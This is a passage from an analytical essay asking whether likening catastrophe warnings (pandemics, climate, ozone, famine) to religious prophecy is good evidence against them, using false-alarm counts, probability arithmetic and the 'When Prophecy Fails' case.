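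Laboratories confirmed only about 18,500 deaths from the 2009 swine flu worldwide, but CDC researchers later estimated that it killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people. That is similar to an ordinary flu season, except that about four-fifths of the dead were under 65. The vaccine arrived too late to prevent many deaths, with one CDC study estimating that it saved only a few hundred lives in the United States. In Europe, doctors linked one brand, Pandemrix, to more than a thousand cases of narcolepsy.

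### Prophets of the next pandemic

Caduff did fieldwork among flu researchers and public health officials in New York in the years after the 2005 alarm. In *Pandemic Prophecy, or How to Have Faith in Reason* (2014), he calls their warnings prophecy and asks how a prophet comes to sound reasonable and authoritative. He attributes this in part to charisma and official standing, but he also thinks prophecy works because it addresses anxieties the audience already has about the future.

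*The Pandemic Perhaps* (2015) follows the warnings after the predicted plague failed to appear. Experts said that the next pandemic was a matter of "not if, but when" and treated each new outbreak as a stand-in for the pandemic still to come, so a year without a pandemic did not count against the warning. According to the publisher's summary, "it was the absence of disease that made preparedness a permanent project".

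Caduff's comparison with religion is the most developed in the pandemic dispute, but it does not claim that the warnings were false. He describes how experts made an uncertain event feel urgent, and the "perhaps" in his title leaves open whether it would happen. The summary refers to "a catastrophe that never occurred", which was accurate in 2015 about the pandemic experts had feared ten years earlier. The faith he describes also only partly resembles millenarian belief. Mostowlansky (2020), in *On Pandemic Prophecy, Unsustainable Lockdowns and the Magic of Numbers*, an interview with Caduff, observes that the prophecy used apocalyptic imagery but offered no hopeful vision of the world afterward.

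### COVID-19 as a test

Experts had foreseen the general danger quite well. In a 2007 review, researchers in Hong Kong called the SARS-like viruses in horseshoe bats, together with the trade in wild animals for food, a "time bomb". In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the WHO and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people and that the world was unprepared. COVID-19 appeared about three months later. The board's figure was several times higher than the pandemic's actual death toll. People still dispute whether the virus reached humans through animals or a laboratory.

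Governments had mostly prepared for flu. Britain's 2017 risk register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths in a flu pandemic, but only about 100 from any other new infectious disease. The planners also misjudged which countries were ready. A 2019 international index ranked the United States first for preparedness and Britain second. Caduff told Mostowlansky that national lockdowns had appeared only in mathematical models, not in official plans, and that governments used very few of the plans they had spent 15 years writing.

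The best measure of the toll is excess deaths, the number of deaths above what was expected from earlier years. It includes people who died of undiagnosed COVID-19 and people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed. The WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, nearly three times the 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths that countries reported.

Some critics again dismissed the danger as faith or fantasy. In February 2020, the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben published an article called "The Invention of an Epidemic". In May, when Italy had recorded more than 28,000 deaths from Covid-19, he wrote that medicine had become a religion.

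Caduff was more careful, but he also underestimated the virus. He objected that researchers at Imperial College London, who produced the March 2020 forecast, had compared the virus with the 1918 flu "without any evidence". He cited a German study as putting the fatality rate among infected people at 0.06 per cent, but that was the share of a town's whole population that had died. The rate among infected people was about 0.37 per cent. At a fatality rate of 0.06 per cent, the virus would have killed about 200,000 Americans even if it had infected all of them. The American death toll passed that number in September 2020.

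His other main criticism holds up better. The Imperial College report left out the social and economic costs of lockdowns, and in India the lockdown cost millions of daily laborers their income. But this is a criticism of how governments responded, and it doesn't make the forecast wrong. The forecast was for deaths if people changed nothing, so the lower toll doesn't refute it. New Zealand kept the virus largely out until it had vaccinated most adults, and had almost no excess deaths through 2021, while the United States had more than 900,000. Being a remote island country helped New Zealand, but so large a difference is still strong evidence that controls and vaccines prevented many deaths.

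### Why a sound warning usually looks false

Counting past pandemics is the simplest way to estimate the yearly chance of another. Flu has caused five since 1890 (1890, 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009), or about one every 27 years. Fineberg gave a similar figure, about three major flu pandemics a century, in a WHO Bulletin interview, *Swine flu of 1976* (2009). Counting works less well for the worst pandemics because there have been so few.

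In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by using smaller epidemics as well. They collected records going back to 1600 and calculated each epidemic's intensity, meaning its deaths divided by the world's population and by how long it lasted. They then fitted a curve showing how much rarer epidemics become as they get more intense. For a rare event, the calculation is roughly

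yearly chance ≈ new epidemics per year × share of epidemics at least that intense

As a made-up example, if two new epidemics began each year and one in a hundred was as intense as COVID-19, the yearly chance of an epidemic that intense would be 2 per cent.

Epidemics become rarer only slowly as their severity increases, so extreme ones are less unusual than one might expect from the milder ones. Marani and colleagues estimated a 38 per cent chance of living through a pandemic like COVID-19, which is about 0.6 per cent a year over a 75-year lifetime. A Duke University press release gave about 2 per cent a year, which would reach 38 per cent in only 24 years. Neither figure is very precise, because the old records are patchy and medicine has changed greatly. The researchers also think the yearly chance could as much as triple in the coming decades as new diseases pass from animals to people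 more often.

If the chance of a pandemic in any year is *p*, the chance of a quiet year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one pandemic in that time is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that one year does not affect the next.

| Yearly chance | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 50 years |
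|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 6% | 17% | 26% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 64% |
| 3% | 26% | 60% | 78% |

If the true chance of a pandemic starting is 3 per cent a year, an expert who warns every January that one could start that year will see nothing happen 97 times out of 100. The expert also has a 54 per cent chance of waiting at least twenty years. Anyone who checks the warning after one year, or even ten, will probably think it was a false alarm. But twenty years without a pandemic are less than twice as likely with no risk at all as with a 3 per cent annual risk, so they are weak evidence against the warning.

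Experts can use this arithmetic in their defence only if they say how likely they think a pandemic is. If the chance were 20 per cent a year, the probability of twenty quiet years in a row would be about 1 per cent, so anyone who had given that estimate should have abandoned it after twenty such years. "Not if, but when" contains no number, so no run of quiet years can count against it. Caduff's criticism is strongest against this phrase and weaker against Kilbourne, whose eleven-year cycle was wrong but did give a date.

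### H5N1 twenty years later

H5N1 has spread much further since 2005, but mainly among animals. A newer form has killed wild birds on nearly every continent, and in March 2024 American officials found it in dairy cows. By late 2025 it had infected about 70 Americans, most of them farm workers with mild illness, and killed one. By then the WHO had counted about 990 human cases worldwide since 2003, nearly half of them fatal. The real fatality rate is probably lower, because mild cases often go undetected, as they did in 2009.

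As of late 2025, the virus was not spreading steadily between people, and international health agencies rated the risk to the general public as low. But in 2012 two laboratories reported that a few mutations let modified H5 viruses spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways respond to flu much as ours do. It is too early to say that the experts of 2005 were wrong about what the virus could do.

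The table scores the dismissal of each alarm, and of the general warning that pandemics will keep coming.

| Claim | Swine flu, 1976 | H5N1, 2005 | H1N1, 2009 | General warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The Fort Dix virus spreads across the country. Dismissal right | A bird virus adapts to spread between people. Undecided | A new pig virus spreads worldwide. Dismissal wrong | Viruses new to people cause pandemics. Dismissal wrong |
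| Size | A million Americans die. Dismissal right | Millions die. Undecided | Tens of thousands die in Britain and in the United States. Dismissal partly right | Some pandemics kill millions. Dismissal wrong |
| Timing | The following winter. Dismissal right | Within a few years. Dismissal right | Within months. Dismissal wrong | A few times a century. Dismissal wrong |
| Without action | An epidemic comes unless nearly everyone is vaccinated. Dismissal right | A pandemic finds the world unready. Undecided | Far more people die without a vaccine. Dismissal right | Far more people die without controls and vaccines. Dismissal wrong |

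Those who dismissed H1N1 as small were only partly right, because it killed more than ten thousand Americans and an unusually large number of younger people. Ignoring the general warning would have done much more harm than ignoring any of the three flu alarms. Most of that harm would have come in a single pandemic, after decades in which the people who ignored the warning seemed to be right.

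## How often has the dismissal been right?

Nobody knows the exact rate. Published counts of failed warnings put the share of false alarms at between about 5 and 100 per cent, and none is based on warnings that critics dismissed as faith. In the six disputes from famine to pandemics, the dismissal was wrong about roughly half of the claims that can be judged so far and right about a third. Six famous disputes are too few to give a general rate.

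### Three counts of false alarms

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, looked for past alarms similar to the one over global warming so they could predict how it would turn out. They searched the literature and asked experts with different views. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011), an unpublished manuscript, reports that this produced 71 suggestions. They kept the 26 that forecast a human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the physical environment, had the backing of experts, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. They judged that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate, that governments acted on 23 of the alarms, and that the action did harm in 20 of those cases.

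Armstrong presented these results to a House subcommittee in March 2011. The written testimony, *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011), describes them as preliminary and lists the cases, from Malthus on population in 1798 to cell phone towers and cancer in 2008. Armstrong and Green rated each forecast themselves. An accurate forecast would have scored +1. Forecasts scored 0 if the predicted harm turned out minor or nonexistent, and −1 if they got the direction of the effect wrong.

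Under the precautionary principle, regulators should act on a serious possible harm before the evidence is complete. Critics often say this produces a great deal of needless regulation. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and confirmed four of them.

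Hansen and Tickner list all 88 in a later chapter for the European Environment Agency. Besides the 1976 swine flu vaccinations, the confirmed cases are:

- a warning label on saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that seems not to operate in people
- American regulators' long reluctance to approve irradiated food
- a 1971 decision to plant extra corn, in case a blight ruined the crop as it had the year before

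The third count covers only climate change. *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2019) contains 79 predictions by public figures, collected from the internet. According to a Carnegie Mellon University press release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), 48 of the predicted dates had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 predictions were wrong.

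| | Analogies to the climate alarm | Allegedly needless regulation | Climate apocalypse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the cases came from | Experts and the literature | Critics of regulation | Internet searches |
| Cases judged | 26 | 88 | 48 |
| Test for a false alarm | The forecast harm was minor, absent or in the wrong direction | Regulators acted, and later science showed with high confidence that the risk was not real | The date passed without the catastrophe |
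| False alarms | 26 | 4 | 48 |

### The same hazards, scored differently

Differences in the questions explain only part of the gap, because two of the lists overlap. Armstrong and colleagues count acid rain, asbestos, CFCs, second-hand smoke, radon and mercury in fish as failed forecasts, while Hansen and Tickner count them as real risks.

Some of these are debatable. For example, an American government review found in 1996 that most forests showed no known damage from acid rain, but that some high-altitude spruce and fir forests did. There is much less doubt about asbestos, which the World Health Organization blames for more than 200,000 deaths a year. Armstrong's list of failures also includes the warning that lead in gasoline damages the brain, which is now one of the best-established findings in environmental health.

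In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the idea of Green and Armstrong's study and checked the two cases he knew something about. He had worked on radon in homes in the 1990s and thought it probably caused several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong had scored the radon warning −1, which taken literally means that radon in homes saves lives. They also gave −1 to the claim that electrical wiring causes cancer. Gelman thought the consensus was that wiring has no effect, so the score should have been 0.

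Gelman also objected that radon and power lines could have harmed only a limited number of people, even if the worst fears about them had been right. That makes them poor analogies to a warning about flooded countries. The same is true of listeria in cheese and salmonella in eggs, which are also on the list even though every case was supposed to involve a forecast of catastrophe.

How a list divides its warnings can matter as much as how it scores them. *Silent Spring* appears among the 26 as "DDT and cancer", so Carson's well-supported claim about birds is not scored. Population growth and famine appears three times, under Malthus, Ehrlich and Meadows.

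The method also did badly on the case it was meant to predict. Armstrong told the subcommittee that, over a century, a forecast of no change would almost certainly be more accurate than the IPCC's projection of 0.03 °C of warming per year. Most of that century is still to come, but the trend over the past 30 years is 0.028 °C per year.

### Who makes the list

People tend to remember a warning as an "alarm" if it proved wrong. They remember the link between smoking and lung cancer as a discovery, though it was once a disputed warning too. Asking experts to name past alarms will therefore produce too many warnings that proved wrong, even if the experts have varied opinions.

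*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) found that predictions that mention uncertainty have a smaller presence online, so the predictions that are easiest to find in an internet search are often the least cautious. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 per cent of their forecasts, and other people did so in fewer than half. Ehrlich and the future King Charles III each made several of the predictions, and 48 misses by a smaller number of forecasters are weaker evidence than 48 independent misses would be. Some of Charles's warnings, like Noel Brown's, were deadlines for action, so the absence of a catastrophe by the date given does not refute them.

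Activists compile their lists less carefully. The Washington Times (2019) reported on one by Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Steven Milloy, who wrote that no apocalyptic prediction had come true by its due date. One of their favorite examples is a 1974 news story about gas destroying the ozone layer. Governments restricted the gas and then phased it out, so Ebell and Milloy are counting averted harm as a failed prediction.

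Milloy's earlier book was also one of the four sources for most of the 88 cases of allegedly needless regulation. Critics of regulation nominated the cases, so it is surprising that only four were false alarms. This count comes closest to measuring how often dismissals are right, because every case began with someone calling the danger unreal or exaggerated.

### Four out of how many?

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between", but that depends heavily on two rules for what counts as one. One rule is that regulators must have acted on the warning. This excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. The claim was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, since large studies found no link and ten of the original paper's thirteen authors retracted that interpretation of their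 results.

The other rule requires "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity never posed the suspected risk. This is hard to reach, because studies rarely rule out a small or delayed effect. (When the chapter appeared, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.) So the biggest category is the undecided one:

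| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would create another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

Undecided cases shouldn't count for either side. Without them, the false positives are 4 of 56, or 7 per cent instead of 5. Adding the unregulated alarms gives 15 of 56, or 27 per cent, which is a little too high because not all of these alarms were baseless. One concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

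If all 32 undecided risks also turn out to be harmless, the critics will have been right about 47 of the 88 cases, or 53 per cent, which is the largest possible figure. The range in the table therefore runs from a twentieth to about half, depending on the definition and on research that nobody had done yet. Even at the top of that range, the critics would have been wrong, or only partly right, about 41 cases they had picked themselves.

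In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) argued that the study had called risks real "even when no real or potential harm has actually been demonstrated". He thought it had sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, mistaken a statistical association for a cause, or counted a company's contamination of its own product as evidence of a real risk. He said such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the study found so few false positives.

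Hansen and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that reading the science is partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. But they say their categories are transparent enough for others to repeat the analysis, and that with so many cases they are confident real false positives are rare.

This only partly answers Cox. Publishing the criteria lets others check them but doesn't make them right, and adding cases doesn't remove a bias that affects all of them. Monosodium glutamate, for instance, is listed as a real risk, though American regulators consider the flavoring generally safe. But Cox would have to overturn many verdicts to reverse the result. If half of the 28 real risks were false positives, there would be 18 false positives among the 56 decided cases, or about a third.

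### A rate nobody has measured

All three studies assessed whether warnings failed. To find out how often people are right to dismiss warnings as faith, someone would have to collect those dismissals, including dismissals of warnings that later came true, and check how many were right. None of the three studies did this, and neither did Allan Mazur, who evaluated 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971.

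These samples are missing the critics who compare warnings to religion. Those critics may be right more often than the average skeptic if they reserve the comparison for the wildest warnings, or less often if they use it when they have no good evidence.

### The six disputes

The verdicts on the six disputes cover 14 separate warnings. As before, each verdict applies to the dismissal, so "wrong" means the warning was sound on that point.

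| Warning | Mechanism | Size | Timing | Without action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass famine | Partly right | Right | Right | Right |
| Resource exhaustion | Partly right | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Ozone depletion | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Wrong | Partly right | Undecided | Undecided |
| Nuclear famine, from 2007 | Wrong | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
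| Global warming | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Climate impacts | Wrong | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Climate collapse | Undecided | Undecided | Right | Undecided |
| Y2K, engineers' warning | Wrong | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Y2K, social collapse | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| H5N1 flu, 2005 | Undecided | Undecided | Right | Undecided |
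| H1N1 flu, 2009 | Wrong | Partly right | Wrong | Right |
| Pandemics in general | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Of the 56 verdicts, 14 are undecided. Among the other 42, the dismissal was wrong in 22 (52 per cent), right in 14 (33 per cent) and partly right in 6 (14 per cent). Pandemics have four rows and ozone has one, so the totals could depend partly on how finely each dispute is divided. Weighting the six disputes equally changes the shares little, to 55 per cent wrong and 28 per cent right.

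These figures are less reliable than they look because verdicts on the same warning tend to agree. Three warnings (mass famine, social collapse from Y2K, and the 1976 swine flu) account for 11 of the 14 "right" verdicts. The sample is effectively six disputes, chosen because they are famous and well documented. A dispute usually becomes famous because something dramatic happened or very publicly failed to happen, and thousands of duller warnings left no such record.

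Six disputes is also a small sample. If someone had drawn six at random and found the dismissal right in three, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent.

The table also doesn't separate dismissals of warnings as apocalyptic faith from other dismissals. It scores the advice to carry on, whatever the reason given, and critics of the ozone and flu warnings mostly gave other reasons. Critics have regularly compared warnings to religion only in the climate dispute. They were wrong to dismiss the warming itself but right to dismiss the predicted dates of imminent collapse.

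But a small sample can refute a general rule. Ozone depletion and global warming disprove the claim that such warnings never come true, and *The Population Bomb* disproves the claim that only fools dismiss them. The dismissal was wrong about the mechanism in 8 of the 12 decided cases but right about the timing in 5 of 11. This difference makes sense because scientists can often test a mechanism in a laboratory, whereas the date of a disaster depends on what else happens in the meantime.

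### Ten warnings at 10 per cent

Suppose experts give ten independent warnings, and each time they honestly and correctly say that there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The chance that all ten pass quietly is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So about a third of the time, none of the ten warnings will be followed by a disaster. A critic could then publish a list of ten failed predictions, even though every expert on it had stated the odds correctly.

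If each predicted disaster has a one in ten chance of happening, a critic who dismisses every warning will be right nine times in ten, on average. Whether this is good advice depends on what the precautions cost. If each disaster would do $100 billion of damage, and spending $2 billion beforehand would prevent it, acting on ten warnings would cost $20 billion. Ignoring them would cost $100 billion on average, five times as much, even though the critic predicts more accurately than the people giving the warnings.

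If each precaution costs more than $10 billion, or a tenth of the damage it prevents, ignoring the warnings becomes cheaper on average, even though the danger is real. The comparison also has to include the precautions' side effects, such as the cases of paralysis after the swine flu vaccinations.

*The Security Guard*, a fable by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes an extreme case. A guard in a dull building concludes that the noises he hears are always the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9 per cent of the time but useless, because his job was to notice the exception. The choice is usually harder than in the story, since a guard can check a noise with little effort, while replacing the world's coal plants is expensive.

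Failed predictions can be excused only if the warners gave low odds, as with quiet years between pandemics. If each of the 48 expired climate predictions had an independent 10 per cent chance of coming true, the chance of 48 misses would be about 0.6 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it would be 62 per cent. The predictions weren't independent, so these figures overstate the evidence, but the record still counts heavily against anyone who claimed high odds. About 43 per cent of the full set of 79 predictions mentioned no uncertainty, and Ehrlich described some of his as a near certainty.

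### Warnings that only survivors can count

A perfect record of failure means very little for warnings of human extinction, because nobody would be left to count one that came true. Rode writes in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts*, "Truly apocalyptic forecasts can only ever be observed in their failure".

Suppose a thousand inhabited planets each receive one warning of extinction. About 500 survive if the true risk is 50 per cent, and about 990 survive if it is 1 per cent. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet record one warning and count it as a false alarm. The recorded false-alarm rate is 100 per cent either way, so the historians can't use it to work out whether the risk was high or low.

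Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this bias the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper in Risk Analysis. Philosophers disagree about how widely it applies. One reply is that people are more likely to exist if the risk was low, so their survival is some evidence of safety, even if the list of failed warnings adds no further evidence.

The excuse doesn't work for smaller disasters. Ehrlich and North can't use it, because a famine that killed 200 million people or a permanent failure of the banks in January 2000 would have left billions of witnesses. Among the warnings in the table, it applies mainly to the suggestion that nuclear winter might wipe out humanity. Even so, survivors of a smaller nuclear war could partly test that suggestion by measuring how high the smoke rose and how far the temperature fell.

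## Is resemblance to religion evidence against a warning?

Resemblance to religion is very weak evidence that a warning is false, because sound warnings of great harm tend to look religious too. Some habits that people associate with cults, such as moving the date after a prediction fails, are much better evidence. Critics can have the same habits, so a fair test has to apply to both the warning and its critics.

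### Where a belief comes from

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief because of its origin, without looking at the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but experiments later confirmed the ring, so the dream no longer matters. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Genetic Fallacy*, repeats a sillier example: "Flight is a religious idea, so the Wright Brothers must be liars." Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, accepts that origins matter when clear evidence is lacking. He thinks people should look at technical arguments first when they exist.

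There is also a legitimate way to argue from origins. If you learn that someone chose a stock tip by flipping a coin, you should ignore the tip, even though the stock may still go up. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* defines debunking as challenging a belief through the process that formed it, instead of presenting counterevidence. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the steps:

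1. Some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. That process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
3. So the person is not justified in believing the claim.

Kahane gives the example of a doting mother who would admire her son whatever he did, so you can't learn anything about him from her praise. Similarly, if people would predict a catastrophe whether or not one was coming, their prediction is weak evidence that one is.

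The first step is harder to show than critics of warnings usually assume. Every belief has causes, and some causes are also good reasons. In White's *You just believe that because* (2010), the narrator believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. A debunker has to show that no better process was at work alongside the off-track one. Kahane discusses a theory that a painful skin disease gave Karl Marx his ideas about alienation. Even if it did, the disease might only have drawn his attention to something he had independent reason to believe. Likewise, a love of wilderness may explain why someone became a climatologist, but it can't explain the temperature readings.

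A successful debunking argument removes one person's justification for a claim without showing that the claim is false. It might work against an activist who has never looked at the data but fail against the chemist who collected them. Kahane adds that both sides of a dispute can be open to debunking. Coliva (2025) notes in *Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge* that philosophers still disagree about how much such challenges achieve.

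### An example with invented numbers

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a sign counts for or against a claim. It is how many times more often the sign appears when the claim is true than when it is false. A ratio of 1 means that the sign is useless, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. The rule for using it is

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose there have been 1,000 warnings, of which 200 were sound and 800 were false alarms. All the numbers here are made up.

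| Sign | Sound warnings with it | False alarms with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance the warning is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral language and calls for sacrifice | 160 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 0.89 | 18% |
| The date moves after it fails, with no explanation | 10 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 0.17 | 4% |

Each warning has a 20 per cent chance of being sound before anyone checks it for resemblance to religion. Finding moral language lowers the chance only to 18 per cent, because such language is nearly as common in sound warnings as in false ones. Finding that the predicted date of the catastrophe was moved lowers it to 4 per cent.

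Nobody has measured the real ratios, but there is good reason to expect the first to be close to 1. An engineer who finds that a dam is about to burst will tell people downstream to leave their homes, press them to persuade their neighbors, and probably have harsh words for the owner who ignored the cracks. The real danger makes her sound urgent and moralistic, demand sacrifices, and seek converts. Rowland told his wife that his work on CFCs might mean the end of the world, and his chemistry was right.

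Long lists of parallels can make this weak evidence look strong. Crichton listed five between environmentalism and Christianity. If a critic found ten such parallels and treated each as a separate sign with a ratio of 0.89, the combined ratio would be

0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.31

and the chance that the warning was sound would fall from 20 to about 7 per cent. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent, and these aren't. Someone who describes pollution as a fall from grace will probably describe cleaning it up as salvation, so ten parallels may be worth little more than one.

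### The best case for the charge

Religious predictions of the end of the world have failed for two thousand years, so a warning that really belonged with them would deserve almost no credence. In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), the historian Norman Cohn traced millenarian movements through medieval Europe. He described the salvation they expected as collective, earthly, imminent, total and miraculous, and he thought that Nazism and communism had inherited some of their fantasies. If he was right, a movement can be millenarian without mentioning God, which is the best reason to take the charge seriously. (The religion scholar Robert Geraci has found similar themes in writing about AI.)

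But Cohn's description fits most technical warnings badly. Molina and Rowland, for example, did not promise salvation, and the only remedy they offered was a different propellant for spray cans. More importantly, prophets' dates fail because visions and verses of scripture have no connection with the events they are supposed to predict. Those failures give no reason to expect a forecast that starts with measured reaction rates to fail as often.

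Garreau (2010), in *Environmentalism as Religion*, uses two broader definitions of religion. The psychologist William James defined it as belief in an unseen order and a desire to live in harmony with it. The philosopher William Alston listed features such as sacred objects, rituals, a moral code, guilt and a cohesive group. Garreau finds that environmentalism fits both definitions fairly well, with Al Gore as a holy man, carbon offsets as indulgences, and heretics such as Freeman Dyson, whom opponents called "a pompous twit". But these definitions are loose. A surgeon who believes in invisible germs and scrubs her hands accordingly comes close to meeting James's.

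Garreau writes that calling environmentalism a faith doesn't make global warming any less real, and he describes the evidence for warming as overwhelming. Critics find the label useful, he explains, because it lets them argue that people can't reason their way to faith, so environmentalism must be irrational and everyone can ignore it. That doesn't follow, because one person can hold as a faith what another has established by measurement. Garreau's own worry is about policy, since he doubts that people who have built their lives around environmentalism could accept nuclear power or deliberate engineering of the climate if the facts came to favor them.

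In *The New Holy Wars* (2010), the economist Robert Nelson describes environmentalism as a secular offshoot of Calvinism, in which people sin by remaking God's creation and suffer for it. He quotes the curses in Deuteronomy, which include drought, crop blight, locusts and disease, and calls climate change "the new book of Deuteronomy". The parallel is real, but Deuteronomy was addressed to people who lived by farming and knew what drought and blight could do. An accurate forecast of harm from a changing climate would mention failed crops too.

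Nelson is more convincing about values than about forecasts. He says environmentalists ignored the economist Robert Mendelsohn, who estimated that moderate warming would do little harm to rich northern countries, because they think changing the climate is wrong in itself. That may well explain why some of them refuse to weigh costs against benefits, but it has no bearing on how much the planet will warm. Nelson also says simply wanting less pollution or less cancer is not a religious belief, which seems to exempt much of the concern about the ozone layer.

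Nelson also treats economics as a religion. In his account, "efficient" and "inefficient" replaced good and evil for many Americans a century ago, tourists visited Hoover Dam as pilgrims, and economists became priests who promised that growth would abolish scarcity and, with it, the cause of sin. If he is right about both environmentalism and economics, disputes between them are disputes between two faiths, and resemblance to religion can't show which has the better forecast.

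### Habits that are better evidence

Ray Evans, an Australian businessman and climate skeptic whom Garreau quotes, makes a weak argument that northern Europe's elites need to believe in sin and redemption, and found them in pollution and sustainable development. His stronger argument is that people who hold beliefs about nature "regardless of any evidence to the contrary" are practicing religion, not science. He gives little support for it, mainly that European policies on metals looked insane to him, but he has identified the right kind of test, because people whose beliefs respond to evidence should behave differently from people whose beliefs don't.

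The clearest difference appears after a predicted date passes without disaster. Leland Jensen, who led a small Baha'i sect in the United States, set twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters between 1980 and 1995. Scientists change their dates too, and sometimes they should, but they should also explain what was wrong with the old forecast and what would show that the new one is wrong. Schneider explained what was wrong with his forecast of global cooling when he gave it up. Ehrlich did neither when he defended his famine forecast by counting deaths from ordinary malnutrition, and neither did the Y2K preachers who kept warning of trouble in January 2000.

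Some believers avoid failure by denying that they made a prediction. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, describes four periods in which the Jehovah's Witnesses calculated the last days in different ways. He argues that neither they nor biblical scholars understand prophecy as a prediction that can fail. That may be a fair account of a religion, but a scientist who took this view would no longer be making a forecast. The phrase "not if, but when", which Caduff heard from pandemic experts, comes close to this view. Being unable to run a test is different from refusing one. Nobody can stage a nuclear war to check for nuclear winter, but researchers have asked for measurements of what would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

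Forecasters who follow the evidence sometimes lower their estimates. If they expect the next study to raise an estimate, they should raise it now, so over many revisions the increases and decreases should roughly cancel. A warning that only gets worse therefore deserves suspicion, though a short run in one direction can be chance. In the early 1980s, the National Academy of Sciences sharply cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss. People who needed a catastrophe to believe in probably would not have published the lower estimate, though critics treated it as an embarrassment.

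Punishing dissent is a weaker sign, because people also punish dissenters from true claims. It mainly makes agreement less informative. If nine in ten researchers would endorse a claim whether or not it was true, because they would lose their jobs for disagreeing, their endorsement is no evidence for it. Insults do much less to suppress disagreement. Dyson's critics were rude to him, but he published his doubts in the New York Review of Books and cheerfully called himself a heretic.

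### When the flying saucers didn't come

Many people believe that failed prophecy makes believers more fervent. Lindzen relied on this idea when he compared believers in global warming to a cult. The idea's best-known source is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

Psychologists studied the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said aliens had told her that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her group first. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group under false pretenses and waited with it. No saucer came, and early that morning Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. *When Prophecy Fails*, the psychologists' book about the group, reports that believers who had avoided publicity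 now sought it and tried to win converts. The psychologists explained this as a way to relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with the facts. Persuading others, they argued, would make the belief feel more plausible.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers to challenge nearly every part of this story. The group had been recruiting for months before the date. In August, Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's main followers, wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of them printed the letter, but the magazine Roundhouse did in September. The psychologists also classified similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining their beliefs to a cemetery salesman, which the book treated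 as part of a period with little recruiting. Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half on 18 December, after the saucers had missed an earlier pickup, and the book presented this as an example of aggressive recruiting.

The researchers also helped produce the behavior they reported. Martin had named Riecken "the favorite son of the Most God", and the group called him Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead gave a long speech about faith, in which he said "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing. She wrote the message calling off the flood. Another observer faked psychic messages.

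The group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later taught under the name Sister Thedra, and Kelly found that none of the 24 volumes of her teachings defended the failed prophecy.

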